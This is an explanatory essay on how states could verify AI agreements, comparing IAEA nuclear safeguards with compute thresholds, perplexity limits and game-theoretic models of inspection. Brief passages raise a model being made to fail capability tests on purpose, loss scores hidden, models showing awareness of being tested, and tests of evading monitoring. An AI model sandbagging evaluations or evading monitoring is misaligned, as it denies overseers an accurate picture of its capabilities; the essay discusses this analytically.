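# Verifying that a state has not developed a dangerous algorithm, and inferring its intent from data

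## The question, and how nuclear inspectors answer theirs

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. If governments agreed to limit dangerous artificial intelligence (AI), one might announce that it has not built an AI system able to break into a rival's computer networks. The rival would have to decide whether to believe this. If it believes a false announcement, its power grid and military communications stay open to an attack it thought nobody could mount. If it doubts a true one, it may build such a system itself and wreck an agreement the other side was keeping.

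Three claims recur in arguments about whether one state could find out if another had developed a dangerous algorithm. The first is that no government would let adversaries inspect it the way the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, inspects nuclear plants. The second is that nobody can prove the absence of an algorithmic capability, since a search that finds nothing may have missed it. The third, more optimistic claim is that with enough data on purchases, construction, communications and people, a government can tell what a rival intends, as distinct from what it can do. If that were true, inspection and proof would matter much less.

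### What the state might have built

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer can follow, such as the steps for sorting a list of names. In AI, the word also covers the methods developers use to train a model, which is the system that training produces.

A model starts as a very large set of numbers with more or less arbitrary values. To train it, a computer gives it examples or tasks, measures how far its answers fall short, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the answer. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a file of numbers, called the weights, which stores what the model learned. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model without repeating the training.

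All this takes compute, the amount of calculation used or available. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total capacity.

### Declaring and balancing

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, while the five members with recognised arsenals submit only facilities from lists they draw up themselves. Safeguards are the agency's system of declarations, measurements and inspections. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) concedes that it is "not possible to provide absolute assurance". It aims instead to provide credible assurance and to deter states from cheating through the risk of early detection.

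The state first tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where, and provides the design of each facility, including the layout and the route material takes through the plant. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the central document, the physical inventory listing. The listing records every batch of nuclear material at a given facility for a given period by type, quantity, location and form (pellets, powder, gas or solution), with any changes since the previous listing.

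Those listings feed a calculation called the material balance, which works like a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 350 kg. It should end the year with 450 kg. If the final count is 447 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Theft could explain the gap, but so could the error in every weighing and chemical analysis, or powder and solution stuck inside pipes. The agency therefore has to decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm.

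It settles this with two probabilities. According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary, the chance of a false alarm, meaning a statistical sign of loss when nobody has taken anything, is usually set at 5 per cent or less. The chance of detecting a real diversion is set at 90 per cent where the agency wants high confidence and 20 per cent where it accepts low confidence. These probabilities determine how precise the measurements must be. If errors follow a normal distribution, a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate flags any gap larger than 1.645 standard deviations. A loss of 8 kg will be detected 90 per cent of the time only if it exceeds that threshold by at least another 1.28 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the whole balance can be no more than 8 ÷ 2.93, or about 2.7 kg. For a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium a year, that is well under one per cent of the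 annual throughput.

The 8 kg is the agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacture, and the IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the significant quantity is 25 kg of that isotope. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components, and sets a timeliness goal, the period within which inspectors should notice an abrupt diversion.

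| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as oxide or other compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as oxide or other compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
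| Uranium enriched below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The top two rows are not quite consistent. A state that seized plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished components in less than a month, although this estimate excludes the time needed for transport and weapon assembly. It also assumes the worst case, in which every necessary workshop already exists and the staff have rehearsed with substitute materials. The IAEA still uses these goals. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report to the agency's board, repeats the one-month figure for highly enriched uranium to explain why checks were overdue after Iran suspended cooperation.

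### Seals, cameras and visits

A material balance is only as reliable as the records and measurements behind it. The IAEA lists ways a state might cheat: falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection, or removing amounts too small to distinguish from measurement error.

Seals and cameras make several of these harder. Once inspectors have measured the contents of a container, they seal it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, they can conclude that nobody has opened the container since. Cameras monitor the places material would have to pass through. Under the agreements, though, accounting for material remains the fundamental measure, and seals and cameras complement it.

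Inspectors then go to the plant. They compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count items, measure some of them, send samples to laboratories, check or replace seals and review the camera footage. They also check that the building matches the design the state submitted. The agency treats certain events as anomalies, including a broken seal, an unreported change to the plant and a discrepancy of one significant quantity or more. Refusing an inspector entry also counts as an anomaly, so a state cannot avoid suspicion by keeping inspectors out. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites.

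### Correct and complete

Everything so far tests whether a declaration is true, which inspectors call correctness. Whether the state declared everything is a separate question, called completeness. If a government declares ten plants and inspectors find each exactly as described, the declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if there is an eleventh plant under a mountain.

For two decades safeguards concentrated on correctness. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* how the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 changed that. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state may sign. A state with a protocol in force reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including its uranium mines, and admits inspectors to places beyond its declared nuclear facilities.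 It also gives inspectors visas that allow repeated entry. In the same period, the agency used its existing powers to introduce environmental sampling. Enrichment and reprocessing shed particles that a laboratory can often identify in a wipe of dust.

The IAEA acknowledges that it needs this wider access. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), it told its board that until Iran applies its Additional Protocol, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared material or activities.

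*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well the wider system has worked. The older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though in each case others discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. Safeguards with an Additional Protocol have no known major failure, but the sample is small. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violation, and the count would not include a violation that nobody noticed. Inspectors also had outside help, since much of the search for secret sites depends on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give them.

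### A conclusion about the whole state

About once a year, the agency compiles what it knows about each country. Krawec sorts the evidence into three streams: what the state reports, what inspectors collect in the field, and everything else, from scientific journals and news reports to information that one state volunteers about another. Analysts check each stream against the others. A state that falsifies its inventory has to keep it consistent with the country's trade figures, satellite pictures and published research, which is harder than falsifying one ledger.

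To decide where to look, analysts work out the plausible routes by which the state could acquire one significant quantity. In one route in the IAEA glossary, the state takes declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and converts the product into metal at an undeclared site. An inspector who could closely watch any one of these steps would have a chance of stopping the whole route. The analysis covers what is technically possible, and the glossary specifies that it involves no judgement about whether the state intends to take any of these routes.

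If analysts find no sign of diversion from declared stocks, secret production at declared plants, or undeclared material and activities anywhere in the country, the agency may draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. Only states with an Additional Protocol qualify. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), 75 states received this conclusion for 2025, and the evaluation was still open for another 63. States without a protocol can at best receive the narrower finding that their declared material stayed in peaceful use.

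The agency searches widely under known rules and reports that it found no indication of a breach. This does not prove that there was no breach, but governments can treat the result as good enough to act on, which partly answers the claim that nobody can prove a negative.

### Inspecting civilians and inspecting rivals

People who propose an "IAEA for AI" often also have in mind the treaties by which Washington and Moscow checked each other's missiles. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear-weapons analyst Panda and his co-author James McKeon (2026) complain that writers on AI conflate the two. The IAEA is an international body that works within a state, checking whether a civilian energy programme is really civilian. Arms control verification runs between states, and the parties themselves judge whether the other side's behaviour fits what both agreed. It has no standard form, and treaties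 have ranged from bringing inspectors deep into military sites to relying entirely on remote sensors.

This distinction matters for the claim that no government would submit to inspection by adversaries. Mayhew and colleagues suggest that safeguards came before arms control inspection because civilian nuclear power is less sensitive than matters that directly affect a state's security. Checks on weapons are also far more complicated because they have to protect secrets about the weapons. The treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and covered warheads only indirectly, through agreed counting rules. So the IAEA's success in 190 states is weak evidence that a great power would open its most sensitive computing sites to a rival, though it is better evidence that governments will accept routine inspection of an industry.

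AI falls on both sides of this line. Like a power station, a commercial data centre usually belongs to a company and does mostly harmless work. A model that an intelligence service trains to penetrate foreign networks is much closer to a warhead, and the same kind of chip can serve either purpose. Baker therefore expects an AI treaty to restrict both companies and governments. Panda judges that the main obstacles to both branches of nuclear verification have been political, even where the technology was also lacking.

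### Which tools carry over to AI

Krawec looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, for both model development and compute. Each was judged on technical difficulty, the need for cooperation between states, the willingness of the parties, and the time required. Three tools that Krawec discusses at length show how widely the results varied.

The agency's open-source database is the most transferable of these tools. Software collects news, company announcements, journal articles and social media posts that match a list of nuclear keywords. It updates twice a day, tags each item by country and facility, and ranks it for relevance with help from AI. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries for the countries they cover, which takes five minutes to an hour a day. A similar database for AI could gather model releases, patents, research collaborations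 and shipping records for chips. Krawec rates this as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

Voluntary reporting ranks in the middle. Some states send the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as trade data on uranium ore concentrate, or quarterly reports where only annual ones are required. AI developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests, and they could add compute use, incidents of misuse and the results of outside audits. The drawback is that a developer, or a government behind it, decides what to leave out.

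As a counterpart to the physical inventory listing, data-centre operators would file confidential lists of their hardware, down to chips, memory, networking and cooling. This proposal gets a low rating, though Krawec considers the idea sound and sees the obstacle as institutional, because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

These ratings show a problem with borrowing the nuclear system piece by piece. The tools that AI governance could adopt now supply context and corroboration, but the inventory, on which the IAEA's calculations depend, would first require a treaty. Even a perfect hardware inventory would show only which chips exist, not what anyone had computed on them.

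Verification might still rely largely on hardware. Baker argues that for training on thousands of specialised chips, the foreseeable problems of verification could become no harder than those nuclear arms control has already managed, provided that engineers first develop ways to check chips without exposing private data and governments set up at least a limited system early. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, expects the supply of chips to be easier to track than the supply of nuclear material. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

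Brundage is less confident about what happens once the chips are installed. Keeping track of the ten largest data centres looks feasible, the top hundred much harder, and the top thousand harder still. Brundage also thinks it at least plausible that some dangerous changes to an AI system would take hours or minutes, so monthly inspections would be of little use against them. By comparison, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, which left time to notice a breach and negotiate.

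Nuclear inspectors are also lucky that uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and give off radiation. As Baker notes, obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb, so inspectors who follow the material are watching the step that matters most. The material balance works because plutonium cannot be in two places at once. If 8 kg have gone to a secret workshop, 8 kg are missing from the store, and a careful enough weighing will show it. But someone can copy a model's weights to another drive and leave the original unchanged, so nothing is missing for an inspector to find. The training method may not even need a drive, because an engineer who understands it can remember it and write it down somewhere else.

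## Turning "no dangerous algorithm" into a claim that can be checked

A treaty that simply forbade "dangerous algorithms" would give inspectors nothing to look for. Its drafters would have to name something more specific, such as a piece of code, a training run, a trained model, a measured capability, a use or an intention.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes cooperative verification between a Prover, which tries to show that it is keeping an agreement, and a Verifier, which draws conclusions from whatever evidence it can get. This works only if keeping the rule and breaking it leave different evidence. If both would look the same even to a Verifier with full access, nobody can verify the rule, even in theory. Many other rules are verifiable in theory but not in practice, because the state hides the evidence or refuses to give a rival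 access to it.

### What each ban would leave behind

If the treaty banned a training method, the evidence would be papers, code and the people who work with it. A violation might be a few hundred lines of code on a laptop. A thorough search could find the laptop but not what an engineer remembers, and once somebody has published the method, banning possession makes little sense.

A training run is easier to look for because it is a physical event. Thousands of chips run together for weeks, draw power, give off heat, and produce logs and intermediate copies of the weights. The obvious violation is a run larger than the treaty allows. A state might disguise one by dividing it among many small sites. Harack and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that training spread over distant data centres will lose little efficiency, so small sites need checking too.

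A trained model is much harder to find than the training run that produced it. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a bank card, and the file gives off no signal until somebody runs it. The state's spies may also have stolen the weights, in which case there was no training run at home to detect. A Verifier could keep a digital fingerprint (a short number calculated from the file's contents) of every banned file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint and leaves the model practically as capable.

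A ban on a capability most directly targets what governments fear. It might forbid any model that can break into a defended network without human help. The evidence is a test result, which exists only if someone tests the right model. A model that violates the ban could score high, or it could score low because its owner arranged for it to fail.

Bans on use rely on evidence that is often found on the victim's systems, such as altered files or an intruder's code. This evidence appears after the harm, and the victim still has to work out who was responsible. Other uses, such as sorting intercepted messages, may leave no evidence outside the user's building. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still limited after five years of serious effort. They consider rules for computation in data centres unverifiable today but verifiable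 after the same five years.

A bare declaration of intent, such as a government's statement that it will use its models only for defence, fails the test in theory. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to a defender who wants to repair them and to an attacker, and the chips, staff and building could be identical in either case. The government could also change its mind overnight without moving a chip. Written orders and attack exercises do leave evidence, and a treaty could ban those, but it would then be banning acts of preparation rather than intent. How well a rival can infer the intent behind such acts is a separate dispute.

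### Having a capability and lacking one

Harack and colleagues list an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. The network-breaking model illustrates the asymmetry. A government can show that it has one by inviting its rival to build a network and letting the model break in. One success is enough proof, provided no human hackers are secretly helping.

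To show that it has no such model, the government would have to make a claim about every model in the country and every way of using each one. A single counterexample would refute this claim, but repeated failures to find one would not prove it, because the Verifier may not have seen every model and the testers may not have tried hard enough with the models they had.

Some negative claims are easy to check, so it is too broad to say that nobody can prove a negative. A harbour master can easily confirm that there is no aircraft carrier in the harbour, because a carrier is enormous and the harbour has clear boundaries. The difficulty depends on how small the forbidden object can be and how much space could hide it. Drafters of AI agreements therefore look for something large that a dangerous model needs.

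### Why most proposals count compute

Most of them focus on compute. Developers also need data and training methods, but chips are physical, and Harack and colleagues judge them easier to place under verifiable controls. Specialised chips also greatly outperform ordinary ones at this work, so a state cannot easily do without them. The researchers expect hardware to stay relevant however AI methods change, since every method needs it to run.

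Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call their compute threshold a proxy. They suggest that an agreement might ideally restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring developers to make an approved case that a model is safe, but they consider the understanding of AI safety too undeveloped for that. They ask instead whether a state can show that it is not conducting a training run above an agreed size. Inspectors would locate the chips, set aside facilities that could not support such a run, and check the rest. This replaces the claim that a state has no dangerous model with the claim that its training runs stay within a set number of operations.

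The substitution can subject a state to needless inspection when a large training run produces a harmless model. It can also let a state comply with the agreement's terms while defeating its purpose, because a small run may produce a dangerous model.

Training compute was a reasonable proxy for a model's capability when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, then used 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a stronger model. Developers have since come to rely on other methods, including distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), artificially generated data and further training in reasoning. Regulators often don't count the compute these methods use.

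### A fixed threshold after three years

Better methods also reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If a model needs C operations today and training becomes g times more efficient each year, then after t years

compute needed = C ÷ gᵗ

Suppose a model today needs exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of g. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) looked instead at the falling price of using models and, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, found a gain of about 3 times a year.

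If one H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 chips. The table shows the requirement over time if it falls by a factor of 3 each year, and at a lower and a higher rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | H100 chips for a 90-day run in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 7,800 |
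| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 32 |

At the middle rate, a state could build the once-forbidden model after three years with under four per cent of the permitted compute.

The range is wide because researchers disagree about what to measure. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest rate, with training data and model size held fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the yearly gain is severalfold, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that the estimates are very uncertain and suggests that better data may account for most of the gain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest rate, comparing the least compute that any model has used to reach each level of capability. That estimate is a poor basis for long forecasts because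 it depends on subjective weights, and extending it for three years would imply that our model could be trained on a single H100 in two weeks.

Still, a violator would be catching up. A state that secretly copies a known capability has no reason to hold its data fixed, and it can learn from the outputs of stronger models, so the 1.6 figure is probably too low for this purpose. A treaty that stopped larger models would slow this somewhat, since there would be fewer new ones to copy.

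Drafters could lower the threshold every year. At the middle rate, though, inspectors who began by looking for clusters of 32,000 chips would have to look for clusters of 1,200 three years later, and far more buildings can hold a cluster of that size.

There is already evidence of this. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosures, also reports that Anthropic has been urging lawmakers since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, so outside estimates of a secret programme's compute may also be wrong.

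On the discussion site LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news very bad for agreements that rely on compute verification. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. McCandlish had spoken of "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov reasoned that if one of those took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods have since become three times more efficient, reproducing it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. These inputs are guesses, but they show that a threshold has to be below the compute needed for the first dangerous model. Drafters would have to set it before anyone knew that amount.

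Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need vast amounts to run experiments, generate artificial data and do reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Limits on a state's total stock of chips would therefore be more effective than limits on a single run, though they would restrict a much larger amount of harmless work.

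### More from the same model

A state can also gain capability without training anything, by using more compute for inference (running a finished model) so that the model works through a long series of steps before it answers. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws around the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to this alternative.

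Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a model breaks into a certain kind of network in 2 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Real attempts by one model tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain would be smaller. Repetition also helps most where success is obvious, as in a network intrusion, and less where someone must check the results, as when a chemist has to find out which of 100 proposed recipes works.

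The weights file is the same before and after, so a record of training runs would show no change. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring every running copy is critical to many possible agreements, but difficult because inspectors would first have to know where all the copies are. Heavy inference occupies chips, so a hardware inventory still puts an upper limit on how much inference a state can do.

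### A limit on prediction

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that applies to the model itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). During pretraining, a model learns to guess the next piece of a text. To score it, testers give it a text it has not seen and record the probability p it assigned to each piece that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log p, using natural logarithms, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

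Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

Perplexity is a useful measure because it reflects improvements in training methods even if the amount of compute stays the same. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The sample is small, and thezvi (2026) relays in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* the philosopher Toby Ord's concern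 that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but objects to using it as a limit, mainly because it doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used, which compare OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests.

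| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. This is a serious defect for an agreement between rivals, because a state needs an upper bound to show that it lacks a capability.

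Kaplan also argues that developers could make their scores look worse while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心 lists ways to do this, such as changing how training winds down or adding a second objective to it. Reinforcement learning could still give the finished model its full capability, and customers do not pay for low loss. Kaplan's argument is about companies, but a government hiding a weapon would have a stronger motive to make its scores look worse.

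The last objection is that a cap would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models from the same generation, scores for misaligned behaviour (conduct the developers did not intend) fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores taken after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.

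Two governments would have further trouble using perplexity. OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different texts and in different units, so nobody can compare their loss values. A Verifier could bring its own secret text, but the Prover would have to supply the model from before reinforcement learning, and could substitute a weaker one. The Verifier could not score a model that the Prover never declared, although the chips that trained it would still have needed a building and power.

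## Why governments refuse inspection by rivals, and what they have accepted

Chips need a building and power, so an inspector knows what kind of place to visit, but the state that owns the building still has to let the inspector in. Suppose the building is in China and the inspector works for the United States, or the other way round. To confirm that a training run stayed below the limit, the inspector wants to count the chips, trace the cables between them and read the logs. Doing this also reveals information that the inspector's military would want if the two countries went to war: where the power supply and cooling are weakest, which parts the country cannot make for itself, who guards the site, and perhaps enough about the network to help a colleague steal the weights.

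This is the strongest reason to think that no government would give a rival the access it gives the IAEA. It applies equally to a state that has kept every promise, because that state also has a cooling plant to protect.

The voluntary safeguards of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states set a discouraging precedent. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, largely because West Germany and others complained that inspection would burden their industries but not America's. The offer excluded anything of direct significance to national security. The other four states also excluded their weapons sites, and the IAEA inspects only a few of the plants the five states have made eligible.

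### Open enough to check, closed enough to be safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a tradeoff between transparency and security stops states from letting rivals inspect them, because access that shows compliance also exposes what an enemy could exploit. They find the common explanation for the rarity of arms control, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side look.

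In their model, state A watches state B, which might arm. In each period they divide a disputed stake worth 1, and A can abandon the bargain at any time for a war or an arms race, at a loss to both sides. B loses k by trying to arm, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt does not succeed in that period, A detects it with probability τ. Spies and satellites give A some chance of detection, and inspectors increase it.

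A deal has to pass two tests. The first is that B must expect to lose at least as much by cheating as it gains:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the weight the states give to the next period compared with this one, G is what B gains by becoming newly armed, and S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides a conflict. The term in square brackets is the chance that B loses this surplus, either because the attempt succeeds and everyone sees the new weapon, or because it fails and A detects it.

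The second test protects B. Let W be what A can expect from a conflict it starts while B is open to inspection, N what B can expect once armed, and C what B gets without a deal. Then

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

The left-hand side is the sum of what the two states could get by abandoning the deal, A by exploiting what its inspectors learned and B by expelling them and arming. The right-hand side is the value of the whole stake over time. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of the stake can keep both states in the deal.

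Some invented numbers show how the tests interact. Let a period be a year and δ be 0.9, so the whole stake is worth 10. A war today would leave A with 5 and B with 3, destroying 2. An armed B could expect 9, and each year's attempt costs 0.1 and succeeds one time in five. The first test then requires τ to be at least 0.43, and the second requires that inspection raise A's prospects in a war from 5 to no more than about 5.9. (If A's gain comes at B's expense, the required τ also rises, to about 0.54 at that limit.)

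| What A can see | Yearly chance of detection | What A expects from a war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures only | 20% | 5.0 | No deal, because cheating pays |
| One agreed factory | 60% | 5.3 | Deal |
| Any military base | 90% | 6.5 | No deal, because inspection exposes B too much |

If the factory visits were not enough to detect cheating, there might be no workable level of access. Something like this happened in 1963. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The two governments had other differences, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground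 tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

The model implies that if inspection gave A no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Access could then increase until A was sure to notice cheating, and A would be no worse off than without a deal. This suggests that negotiators should focus on making inspection less useful to an attacker.

It also assumes that enough access makes detection certain, which may not hold for AI. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors could have blanketed Iraq and watched every possible weapons facility. But copied weights are so easy to hide that, under a ban on possessing an AI model, the chance of detection might be too low however much access inspectors had. Coe and Vaynman's model also leaves out false alarms, though they concede that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, since a state could comply and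 still be punished.

Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on Iraq, the period between the world wars, and the Cold War. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships without any inspectors, because a battleship under construction was hard to hide from spies and newspapers. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused them. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France learned of the shortage, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government short of advanced chips could have the same motive for keeping inspectors out.

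### Where a data centre falls

How severe the tradeoff is depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) place each technology on two scales in *Dual Use Deception*. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and doing so exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high.

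| | Few uses | Many uses across the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: few technical obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals that rely on intelligence or restrict inspectors |
| Military use hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no deals |

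They checked this against 24 military technologies and the attempts to control them. The bottom right corner, their "dead zone", contains five technologies and one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In 1978 and 1979 Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not devise a way to show that it was harmless. Inspection might have settled the matter, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information inspections disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk". In 1987, however, the two governments agreed to elaborate inspections of missiles.

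Data centres appear to belong in the same category. A satellite can identify one by its size and power supply, but an observer cannot tell military computing from civilian computing because the chips look the same. Military and civilian uses are also highly integrated. A commercial hall may serve banks, hospitals and a defence ministry at once, so an inspector checking one customer could learn about the others. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect states to refuse to disclose their algorithms, and suggest rules on behaviour instead.

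This verdict is an extrapolation. AI was not among their 24 technologies, because they left out both components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, thinks the computing used for the most advanced models "sits uneasily between the cases", since a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical thing.

The wording of a rule can also reduce the need to distinguish military from civilian activity. If a compute threshold applies to every training run, an inspector does not have to decide whether a run is military. Coe and Vaynman give a similar example from between the wars, when the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including tractors. Spies could have verified compliance, but the ban would have ruined farming and trade. A universal compute limit would likewise make verification easier while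 placing a burden on AI companies.

The remaining factor, integration, depends partly on how a country builds. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, but within a decade they had agreed on limits without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. In the later article, Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that military rockets had moved into hardened silos while larger rockets for space exploration still flew from well-known launch sites, so analysts could easily tell them apart. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments can make a technology easier to verify by changing how they deploy it. For AI, they could confine large training runs to dedicated sites with no other customers, so that an inspector would learn less about unrelated work.

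### When inspection helps an attacker

Governments have good reason to fear that inspectors will spy on them. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup.

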